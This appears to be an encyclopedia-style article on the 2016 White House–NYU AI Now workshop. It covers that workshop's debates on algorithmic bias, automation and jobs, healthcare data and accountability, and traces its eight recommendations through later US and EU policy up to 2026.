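# AI Now 2016: the White House and New York University workshop on the near-term social and economic effects of AI

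## How the White House came to hold the workshop, and who ran it

AI Now 2016 was an event held in New York on July 7, 2016, about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society and the economy over the following five to ten years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the White House National Economic Council hosted it with New York University (NYU). About 100 invited specialists attended a closed workshop during the day, and anyone with a free ticket could attend a symposium in the evening. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the event.

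The workshop matters in the history of AI policy mostly because of what Crawford and Whittaker did afterwards. In September 2016 they published a summary with eight recommendations, the AI Now 2016 Report, and in November 2017 they launched the AI Now Institute to research the social consequences of AI. The institute lists the 2016 workshop as the first of its annual symposia, although the workshop took place sixteen months before the institute launched.

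The event was also the last in a series of public workshops on AI that the Obama administration ran in its final year. In their opening talk at the next symposium, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), Crawford and Whittaker described the 2016 event as part of a wider effort to develop AI policy. They said the effort had stalled under President Trump.

### The Future of AI initiative

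Congress created OSTP in 1976. It advises the president on policy and budget questions involving science and technology, and its director manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their work in those fields. The National Economic Council advises on economic policy and coordinates it within the White House. Neither OSTP nor the National Economic Council regulates companies.

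On May 3, 2016, Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, published a post announcing what the White House came to call its Future of AI initiative. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces much of the post. Felten wrote that after years of slow progress, a run of breakthroughs had brought AI new momentum and investment. AI could still do only narrow, specific tasks, he wrote, but its influence was growing in medical diagnosis, teaching and self-driving cars. He expected AI to create some jobs and phase out others. He also warned that AI systems can behave in surprising ways, while people increasingly relied on them to advise decisions and operate machinery.

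The government wanted to use AI as well as examine it. Felten wrote about pilot projects to improve public services, including in fields with little history of using advanced technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice. According to Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*, he told the audience at the public symposium in July that people had a responsibility both to make the benefits of AI real and to address its risks.

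Before the initiative began, the administration had issued three reports on "big data", the large collections of records from which AI systems learn. One of them, from 2014, raised the question of how to keep decisions fair when software makes or guides them. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, builds on all three.

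In May Felten announced public workshops, a new interagency subcommittee and a public report before the end of the year. The subcommittee's job was to follow progress in AI inside and outside government and to coordinate what federal agencies did with it. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff.

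A request for public comment followed in June. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, previewed it at Stanford University on June 23, where she asked how the government could bring everyone into the conversation. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on June 27 and listed eleven topics. The first four matched the subjects of the workshops Felten had announced: law and governance, the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Most of the others concerned research gaps, scientific training, data sets and prizes for useful applications. The office capped each answer at 2,000 words and set a deadline of July 22, so people who attended the New York event still had two weeks to respond.

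OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on September 6 and described the respondents as individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies. Terah Lyons was a policy advisor to Smith and the contact for the request. The notice had appealed to "the views of the American people", but the responses were few and the respondents chose themselves, so the comments are a poor guide to what the public at large thought. The workshops drew far more people. According to the National Science and Technology Council, more than 2,000 attended in person in total, and over 3,500 more watched the Washington workshop online.

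### Four workshops or five

OSTP co-hosted every workshop in the series. The National Economic Council joined it for two, the Seattle workshop on law and the New York workshop on social and economic effects.

| Date (2016) | City | Co-hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | OSTP, National Economic Council, University of Washington | AI, law and governance |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | OSTP, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
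| June 23 | Palo Alto | OSTP, Stanford University | Emerging topics and societal benefit |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | OSTP, Carnegie Mellon University | Safety and control |
| July 7 | New York | OSTP, National Economic Council, New York University | Social and economic impacts |

Published accounts disagree about how many workshops there were, because the Stanford event was a late addition. Felten announced four in May, and Inside Privacy (2016), a law firm's blog, listed their locations the next day as Seattle, Washington, Pittsburgh and New York. The Stanford event was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, which the US government was hosting on the campus that week. Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016) advertised it only three days ahead. More than 300 people heard 15 speakers over four hours, according to Stanford Report's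 *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016).

The White House planned four workshops but held five, and some sources kept the older count after the plan changed. OSTP's request for comment, filed the day after the Stanford event, still referred to four workshops. The Computing Community Consortium, a co-host of the Washington workshop, called New York "the fourth and final workshop" in a June 28 blog post, *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On July 7 the technology news site GeekWire listed the earlier stops as Seattle, Washington, D.C., and Pittsburgh, leaving out Palo Alto, and the AI Now Institute's page on the event still gives the number as four. In September, Felten and Lyons wrote of five events, and the October 2016 federal report lists five.

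The earlier workshops had turned the discussion toward the near future. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that many speakers, especially in Seattle, wanted to prioritize short-term problems over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as a person at every kind of task. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who opened the Seattle meeting, argued that there was plenty of time to deal with distant questions and that jobs and privacy should come first. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group mainly concerned with extreme risk from advanced AI, and she argued that work on the nearer problems would also help with the later ones.

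Crawford was among the speakers in Seattle, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). She talked about accountability and how hard it is to make a program transparent when nobody can see how it reaches its results. She and Whittaker had both been involved in the series from the beginning. On the day of Felten's announcement, Darrow's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) named them both as scheduled speakers.

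### The organizers and their sponsors

The host within NYU was the Information Law Institute, a research center at the law school. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the chairs were Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group. Google Open Research and Microsoft Research also supported the event, so two companies with a large commercial interest in AI backed a discussion of its social harms and employed both of its chairs.

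This is a reason to look closely at the agenda, though it doesn't show that either company shaped it. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, criticized Google that night, telling the audience that the company had chosen not to correct a racial bias she had found in its advertising. The AI Now Institute has since stopped taking corporate money.

### The day and the evening

One of the invited participants in the experts' workshop was Michael Zimmer, who directed CIPR, an information policy center at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The center described the participants as leaders from industry, academia and civil society, and said the aim was to connect communities that did not usually work together. Before the event, the organizers sent participants a set of background papers, called topic primers, each of which outlined the opportunities and problems that AI presented in one of the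 event's subject areas.

It is less clear who formally hosted the experts' workshop. The National Science and Technology Council noted that at each of the five stops, the co-hosts from outside government organized separate meetings, which government staff attended. The closed session in New York fits that description. If it was one of those meetings, NYU hosted it, officials attended as guests, and only the evening session was strictly a White House workshop. The AI Now Institute treats the two sessions as halves of a single symposium and has published videos from both.

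The public symposium ran from 5:30 to 8 p.m. at NYU's Skirball Center for the Performing Arts. Public tickets had sold out by the day before, according to a staff message in *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016) from Data & Society, a New York research institute with many people on the program. Besides Felten, the administration's speakers included Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council and David Edelman, who advised the president on economic and technology policy. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, spoke about AI and jobs. Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor, and Alicia Glen, a deputy mayor of New York City, also took part.

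### From five themes to four

In May, the White House announced the New York workshop with five themes: social inequality, labor, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. By July, financial markets was no longer a theme. NYU Law and the AI Now Institute both list the remaining four without explaining the change.

Crawford did explain why those four mattered. She called them "the structural issues of the present" and reduced them to questions about power: who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked, and who would face the risks. She said these questions were pressing because people increasingly depended on the systems. The questions apply fairly directly to the chosen areas. An employer may pick the software that screens applicants, and a hospital may pick the software that helps to diagnose patients, but the applicant or patient suffers if the software is wrong.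 The same could be true of a borrower and a bank, so this reasoning doesn't explain why the fifth theme was dropped.

The chairs' case also rested on timing. Inverse reported that they saw AI at a crossroads, with companies moving fast and public policy outdated or missing. City services were already using AI, often unnoticed. The organizers therefore kept to a horizon of five to ten years, so that they could discuss systems in use or close to it while there was still time to influence how institutions adopted them.

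### Legal standing

AI Now 2016 was a non-binding consultation. Participants had no rules to draft or vote on, and OSTP could not have enforced any. Officials were there to listen and to explain what the administration was doing. The National Science and Technology Council described the whole workshop series as a way for people in government to learn from experts and the public.

The link between the workshops and the promised federal report was loose. In May, Felten wrote that the workshops would feed into the report. In the June request for comment, OSTP wrote only that they "may feed into" a report. By October, the National Science and Technology Council described its report as one that "follows" the workshops, which establishes little beyond the order of events.

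The AI Now 2016 Report has even less official weight. Crawford and Whittaker issued it as the organizers' own summary (version 1.0, dated September 22, 2016), and it is not a government document. A disclaimer states that it does not represent the views of the event's hosts, sponsors or participants. Its eight recommendations therefore cannot count as the position of the White House, NYU, Google or Microsoft, or as something the 100 experts agreed on.

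## What participants argued about inequality, jobs, healthcare and accountability

The speakers' emphasis sometimes differed from that of the AI Now 2016 Report. They were closest to it on inequality and further from it on jobs, where President Obama's top economic adviser wanted more AI, while Crawford and Whittaker wanted closer attention to who controls it at work.

### Inequality

AI systems can reproduce errors and injustices in the records they learn from. In the AI Now 2016 Report, Crawford and Whittaker distinguished two ways in which data can be biased. The data may be incomplete or misrepresent the people they describe, or they may accurately measure an unfair process. Their example of the second was a program that learns to predict career success from the promotion records of an industry that has favored men. Even if those records were accurate, the program would learn to rate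 women lower.

Better data collection can fix bad measurement, but collecting more promotion records would only give a more precise picture of the unfair industry. Somebody would still have to decide what a fair result looks like.

Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, described a possible case of this at the public symposium. A reporter interviewing her searched for her name on Google and saw an advertisement for a site that sells arrest records, though Sweeney had never been arrested. She then tested whether such advertisements appeared more often for black people. In autumn 2012 she searched for 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were typical of either black or white Americans. She searched both Google and the Reuters news site, which carried advertisements supplied by Google.

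One company, Instant Checkmate, advertised public records in several wordings, only some of which contained the word "arrest." On the Reuters site, 60 percent of its advertisements for black-identifying names used the word, against 48 percent for white-identifying names. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. Sweeney also applied a rule that US regulators use for employment discrimination. They compare how often two groups get the better outcome, and they treat a ratio below 80 percent as disproportionate. Sweeney counted an advertisement without the word "arrest" as the better outcome. The rates were 40 percent for black-identifying names and 52 percent for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77 percent.

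The cause of the gap is less certain than some reports suggested. Inverse attributed it to people clicking more often on these advertisements when they searched for a black-sounding name, which led Google's system to show them more. Sweeney had offered this only as a possibility. According to the BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names*, she was reluctant to name a cause without knowing more about how Google's advertising system worked. Google denied any racial profiling and said that advertisers choose their own keywords. Instant Checkmate also denied it. According to HuffPost's *Google's Online Ad Results Guilty Of Racial Profiling, According To New Study*, the company had told Sweeney that it did not vary its wording by first name. If clicks were the cause, the case resembles the promotion example, because the system would have measured people's behavior correctly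 and repeated their prejudice.

GeekWire also mentioned a study of software that scores criminal defendants. This was almost certainly "Machine Bias," which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica had published six weeks earlier. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who were not charged with a new crime, the software rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the software, replied that black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at similar rates, so a given score meant the same thing for both groups.

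Both claims can be true. Suppose that 60 percent of the people whom a program labels high-risk reoffend, and 30 percent of those it labels low-risk, whatever their race. If the program labels 60 out of 100 people in one group high-risk, 24 of those 60 do not reoffend, and neither do 28 of the other 40. So 24 of the 52 people who do not reoffend (46 percent) were wrongly labeled high-risk. If the program labels only 20 out of 100 people in another group high-risk, the same arithmetic gives 8 out of 64, or about 13 percent. In September 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that an imperfect score cannot pass all such tests of fairness at once if the groups reoffend at different rates.

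That proof strengthens the proposal Sweeney made in July. She wanted AI programs to follow norms society had agreed on: "I want the people we elect controlling those norms, not the technology itself." An engineer who has to choose between two kinds of fairness is making a political decision, perhaps without noticing. Sweeney also wanted programs to be open to testing and inspection, and compared this to the safety tests and Consumer Reports reviews of physical products.

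Some participants hoped that AI would reduce discrimination. Alicia Glen, the deputy mayor, said that at its best it could promote equity, but she also warned of discriminatory effects, intended or not. There is a good case for the hope, because employers and judges have prejudices too, and software can be tested for bias by running it two thousand times with only the defendant's name changed, which is impossible with a judge. Sweeney had argued after her study that technology could do more to counter discrimination.

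The disagreement is about how much engineers can fix. Someone who sees bias as a defect in the data can expect to remove it. Crawford and Whittaker's point about unfair processes implies that some bias will survive even when the data are correct. They also discussed insurance, which is a hard case for the optimists because greater accuracy can make matters worse. An insurer that knew exactly which customers would fall ill could charge them more or turn them away, and engineers would have no error to correct.

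### Jobs

Jason Furman probably spoke at the experts' workshop and not to the evening audience, because his prepared text refers to "this morning." In an extract reprinted in *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2016), he said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. He expected its economic effects to resemble those of earlier technologies, and thought the first reaction to almost any innovation should be to ask how to get more.

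His reason was productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, which largely determines how fast average pay can grow. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published that December, gives US productivity growth as 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 and only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. Robots had added about 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, but AI had not yet made much difference.

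AI's resemblance to earlier technologies did not entirely reassure Furman. He said that over the centuries about 95 percent of people who wanted work had found it, but that this depended on wages adjusting. The Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) quoted his worry that people would keep their jobs only "because we are willing to do them for lower wages." Furman (2019), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation*, repeated much of the speech and gave supporting figures. In 1975, full-time workers with only a high school degree earned more than 70 percent as much as college graduates. By 2016 they earned just over 50 percent. Meanwhile, the share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent.

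He also rejected a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as an answer to automation. In July he argued that it meant giving up on people's ability to adjust, and he preferred education, training and help with finding work. In his 2019 chapter he added that existing programs give most of their money to poorer households, so replacing them with equal payments to everyone would leave the poorest with a smaller share unless taxes rose a great deal.

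At the public symposium, Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia said that automation had already destroyed many routine jobs, those made up of a fixed set of tasks, and that they were not coming back. These have often been middle-income jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly-line work, whereas Furman expected the next wave to hit the lowest-paid hardest. David Edelman, the White House adviser, cautioned that the change might be "less exotic than we envisioned" and would not come all at once. He and Siu thought that people would have to keep learning new skills throughout their working lives.

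Crawford and Whittaker's AI Now 2016 Report gives more attention to people who keep their jobs but are managed by software. Scheduling software lets a shop match its staff to the number of customers it expects. The shop saves on wages, but its workers may not know from week to week how many hours they will get. Uber's software assigns trips and sets fares, and the company knows far more than its drivers about how the software does this. This argument suits the organizers' near-term focus because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

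Ride-sharing shows how differently the two sides framed the subject. In the December federal report, the economists counted about 364,000 self-employed drivers and estimated that driverless vehicles threatened 90 to 100 percent of their jobs. Crawford and Whittaker were concerned with the terms under which those drivers already worked. The two concerns are compatible, and Furman's 2019 chapter lists stronger collective bargaining as a possible remedy. But retraining, the remedy he stressed in July, would do little for a driver who already has the necessary skills and cannot question the fare.

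### The 83 percent figure

Furman's best-known evidence that automation would hurt low-paid workers most came from his own council. The figures, which originally measured something else, are usually cited as showing that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more.

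They first appeared in February 2016, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. The council used the probabilities of automation that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had assigned to 702 occupations in 2013. It matched these to the occupations' typical hourly wages in 2010, sorted the occupations into three wage bands and found median probabilities of 0.83, 0.31 and 0.04.

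A median of 0.83 means that half the occupations in the band scored at least 0.83 and half scored no more. It does not give the share of jobs at risk, because very different bands can have the same median. If every occupation had scored 0.83, all of them would have been likely candidates for automation, but if slightly more than half had scored 0.83 and the rest 0.10, only about half would have been. The council also does not mention weighting occupations by number of workers, so a small occupation may have counted as much as a large one.

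The meaning of the 83 percent figure began to shift on the day it was published, when the Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) reported an 83 percent chance that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs. In December the Executive Office of the President described the figure as a share of jobs, although the axis of its chart still read "Median Probability of Automation." Furman's slides, *Is This Time Different?* (2016), had labeled the same chart correctly eight days earlier, but his 2019 chapter described the 83 percent as a share of occupations.

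The original probabilities were rough. Frey and Osborne had classified 70 occupations by judgment as either certain or impossible to automate, then used a statistical model to extend the pattern to the rest. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* called the classification speculative because it did not rely on jobs that machines had already replaced. The probabilities also covered only technical feasibility, and an employer may still find a person cheaper than a machine.

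Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over individual tasks, and most jobs combine several. A school bus driver, for instance, also looks after children. Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk, but the OECD researchers estimated that only 9 percent were at risk of disappearing completely. They agreed, however, that less educated workers were more exposed, which mattered more to Furman's argument than the 83 percent figure did. They estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

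The evidence so far has gone against the argument. US unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in early 2023, its lowest since 1969, and after the pandemic pay rose faster for the lowest-paid workers than for the highest-paid as employers competed for staff. Through 2024 the share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labor force stayed close to 89 percent. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, whose forecast covered "roughly the next decade or two" from 2013 and did not count new jobs. The type of AI has also changed. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues estimated which jobs were most exposed to language models and found that higher-paid jobs were generally more exposed, the reverse of the pattern in Furman's chart.

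### Healthcare

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the most concrete case for AI in medicine. His company was working with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to train a program on a million digitized eye scans to recognize early signs of diseases such as macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy. Spending less time on diagnosis would give doctors more time for treatment. Suleyman said that an independent panel reviewed the company's work in Britain, where privacy rules were stricter than in the United States, and that forums of patients and clinicians advised the company.

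Sweeney replied, with what GeekWire took as a hint of sarcasm, that he could move much faster in America, saying, "In the United States, you just get the data." She was exaggerating, since federal law restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with medical records, but the law does not cover much of the health information that people give to apps and websites. Sweeney said she wanted to get everything she could out of the technology, and that public policy had failed to keep pace.

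Suleyman's safeguards had a mixed record. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records for a different project. Britain's rules had some force, but they had not prevented the transfer. The review panel ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that its health team would move to Google. DeepMind had set up the panel voluntarily, and its parent company had no obligation to keep it.

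Crawford and Whittaker wrote in the AI Now 2016 Report that medical data are skewed because some groups take part in fewer studies or see doctors less often. A program trained on such data may work well for well-represented groups and badly for others. Neither privacy law nor a review panel would necessarily solve this problem. Better data can reduce the bias, since it comes from bad measurement. But collecting the missing data means asking for more information from people who may have good reasons not to give it, which works against the privacy that Sweeney wanted to protect.

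Lucy Suchman, who studied human-machine interaction at Lancaster University, doubted that machines should do some kinds of work. She asked what grounds there were for believing that a robot could do "the work of care." For elderly people, she suggested more inventive living arrangements and better pay for caregivers. Her objection applies where a health service treats a shortage of caregivers as a technical problem. If care work is badly paid because people undervalue it, using a robot would not change that. The objection does not apply to the Moorfields project, in which the program looks for patterns in images and a doctor cares for the patient. The December federal report also assumed that people would still have to explain treatments to patients and guide them through.

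### Accountability

When software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole, the person affected may have no record of the reasons and nobody to appeal to. Crawford and Whittaker argued that such decisions shift power toward those who build and run the systems. To get redress, people have to learn that software was involved, find out what information it used, and then reach someone who can change the result. An institution can block this process by keeping no records.

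Sweeney's experience shows how much this can demand. She needed a lucky accident and thousands of searches, and still could not get Google to act. Most people who lose a job offer because of such an advertisement would never find out.

Nicole Wong, the former deputy chief technology officer, said that many people, including AI researchers, worried about a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use big data and those it affects. Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council applied the concern to the police, saying that AI could greatly improve their work or lead to serious abuses of power and privacy. He asked who should have access to the data and for how long. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), the panelists also discussed consent to the use of data and what to do with footage from officers' body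 cameras.

The speakers differed on who should hold the builders of AI systems to account. Suleyman pointed to reviewers appointed by his company, alongside regulators. Sweeney wanted elected officials to set the standards and outsiders to test systems against them. Crawford and Whittaker put more weight on a person's ability to contest a decision. Testing and appeals catch different failures. No one could have discovered the pattern in the arrest advertisements from a single search, and a program that passes every test of group fairness could still refuse someone a loan because of a mistake in their file.

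## The eight recommendations and what became of them

The AI Now 2016 Report is dated September 22, 2016, eleven weeks after the workshop. Most of its eight recommendations call for research or for changes to rules, and most do not name anyone to carry them out. Twenty days after the report's date, the National Science and Technology Council published the October 2016 federal report, which has 23 recommendations. The table gives the problem behind each of Crawford and Whittaker's recommendations and the closest match in the federal report.

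| Problem | AI Now 2016 Report | Closest federal recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few large organizations can afford to build AI | Widen access to data, computing power and training | 2: release more government data |
| Labor rules do not fit work under software managers, and automation may remove repetitive jobs | Update the rules; study retraining and other ways to distribute income | 15: publish a study of AI and jobs |
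| People may not know that software misjudged them, or have any way to object | Research ways to measure fairness, notify people, let them contest decisions and perhaps opt out | 16 and 17: evidence of fairness in federal systems and grants |
| Two US laws could make it illegal for outsiders to test AI systems | Clarify that neither law restricts research into AI accountability | None |
| Nobody has a rigorous way to assess what AI systems do to society | Develop methods and help government agencies use them | None, though 16 and 17 overlap |
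| Designers may know little about the people their systems affect | Design systems with members of those communities | None |
| The people who build AI have similar backgrounds and training | Bring in a wider range of people and disciplines | 14: study the AI workforce, including its diversity |
| Codes of ethics do not reflect how people now use AI | Revise the codes; require courses in ethics and civil rights | 18: teach ethics with computer science |

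### The October 2016 federal report

The National Science and Technology Council advised federal agencies that used AI systems for important decisions about individuals to take extra care that the systems were effective and fair, and to rely on evidence from testing. It also advised agencies that help state and local governments pay for such systems to review their grant terms. This advice was more practical than most of the AI Now 2016 Report because it specified who should act and gave them some leverage. For example, a police department that wanted federal money might have had to show that its software worked.

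But that evidence would go to officials rather than the person affected. The October 2016 federal report makes no recommendation on notice, appeals or opting out, although the council heard and recorded an argument that led in that direction. One workshop speaker compared AI to a government agency, which receives power because of its expertise but has to respect due process, the principle that people should get notice and a fair hearing before the government acts against them. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for decisions that people delegate to machines.

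It also left out the two research laws, even though it described a kind of research they could obstruct, in which testers feed a system invented data. Testing a company's website this way may mean creating fake accounts, which many sites forbid.

Other recommendations match only in part. The council wanted agencies to release more data for training AI but did not recommend giving outside researchers computing power. It proposed a study of how to make the AI workforce larger, better and more diverse, noting that women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984. Crawford and Whittaker also wanted more people from other disciplines, a need the council acknowledged in a footnote. The council made no recommendation about professional codes of ethics. It did not recommend design with affected communities either, and only suggested that social justice organizations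 consider working with AI researchers.

Some of these gaps reflect the council's view of regulation. People who answered the request for comment generally thought that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that stage, and the council preferred to start from existing rules. A general right to appeal against private companies' software would have needed a new law.

There is limited evidence that AI Now 2016 influenced the October 2016 federal report. The council named the New York workshop as one of three where justice, fairness and accountability were a common theme. It also quoted Furman's speech there in support of more federal spending on AI research, and listed the event's full title in its references. The council did not cite the AI Now 2016 Report, which may have come out too late, though it did cite a federal policy on automated vehicles released on September 20, only two days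 before the date on Crawford and Whittaker's report. Officials could also have picked up ideas at the workshop without citing anyone. But speakers in Seattle and Washington had raised the same concerns about fairness, and the administration had been writing about them since 2014, so it could well have made the same recommendations without the New York event.

### The December 2016 report on jobs

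The Executive Office of the President published its study of jobs on December 20, 2016. It proposed investing in AI, training people for new jobs and supporting workers who lost out. The United States was spending 0.1 percent of its economic output on programs such as job training, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in OECD countries. Raising the main federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would match Germany's spending as a share of output and pay to train 2.5 million more people a year, at $6,000 each. The office also backed President Obama's proposal for wage insurance, which would replace up to half the pay people lost when they had to take a worse-paid job.

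This report contains the clearest trace of the New York workshop in either federal document, a boxed extract from Furman's speech in which he argues against a universal basic income. Crawford and Whittaker had recommended research into other ways of distributing income, of which a basic income is the best known, but they had not endorsed it. The reference list again includes Furman's speech but not the AI Now 2016 Report.

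On labor rules, the Executive Office supported a higher minimum wage, wider overtime pay and stronger unions. These could have helped people whose shifts or fares depend on software, but the section on bargaining power did not discuss such software. The administration had only a month left and described the response as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors." Many of its proposals needed money or laws from a Republican-controlled Congress.

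### Access to computing

The US government's main effort to widen access is the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers and teachers can apply to use supercomputers, data sets and commercial AI tools. Its best-documented origins are in a 2020 campaign for a "national research cloud" by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, rather than in the AI Now workshop. A law that took effect in January 2021 set up a task force to plan a shared resource, and in January 2023 the task force proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

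The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched a pilot in January 2024. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs two of the six supercomputers chosen for the pilot, described it as a first step toward shared infrastructure that would "democratize access" to the resources AI research needs (TACC, 2024). The pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, and more than 25 private-sector partners have taken part.

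The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. When NSF invited proposals for a center to run the permanent service, it said that many researchers and educators lacked the tools to investigate basic questions about AI and train students, a reason close to Crawford and Whittaker's. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will receive $35 million over five years. A month earlier, NSF had announced a $100 million program of regional hubs, starting with ten, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. The partners will include state and local governments.

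These sums are small for the field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the entire hub program would not have paid for one leading model of that time. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such computing, and the cost of the hardware, are rising faster than public investment. The resource helps academics study AI and use it in their work, but it does little to change who can build the most powerful systems. The AI Now Institute itself objected to the plan in 2021, arguing that it could deepen universities' dependence on large technology companies.

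### Notice and redress

European law already covered part of this recommendation when Crawford and Whittaker wrote it. The European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, ten weeks before the workshop, and it began to apply in May 2018. The regulation generally gives people a right not to face decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when the person consents, but the company must still let them ask for human review and contest the result. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

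The obvious way around this is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers systems that only assist a human decision. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants will have to tell them, and an applicant whom the decision seriously affects can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and the member states both supported postponing the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December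 2027.

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal law requires notice of automated decisions. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, set stricter rules for the government's own systems. It told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, to offer human review and, where practicable, to let people opt out. These requirements were in force for four months from December 2024.

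The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025. Agencies still have to test systems that could seriously affect people and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. But the new memorandum does not separately require agencies to notify people or let them opt out. This also weakens the appeal, because someone who does not know software was involved has less reason to ask for a review.

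The 2024 rules drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in 2022. Rashida Richardson, a former director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, joined OSTP in 2021. She may have brought ideas from the institute into government, but that would not show that those ideas came from the 2016 recommendation.

### The research laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. If breaking a website's terms of service counts as exceeding access, researchers who invent job applicants to test a hiring site are committing a crime. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

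Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and fellow researchers sued the government over the computer crime law on June 29, 2016, eight days before the workshop, so AI Now 2016 did not prompt their case. They wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms of service in this way would not be a crime under the law. The decision came from a trial court, so it did not bind other judges.

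The Supreme Court narrowed the law for the whole country in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in exchange for money. The Court ruled that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits. The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put something off limits or a technical barrier, such as a password, is needed. Its opinion does not mention the AI Now 2016 Report.

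In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also listed conduct that would not justify charges on its own, including creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is almost exactly what Sandvig's group had planned. But the protection for security research may not cover a bias test that gets past a technical barrier, because racial bias is not a security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration can change it.

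A company can also stop research without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying political advertising on its site.

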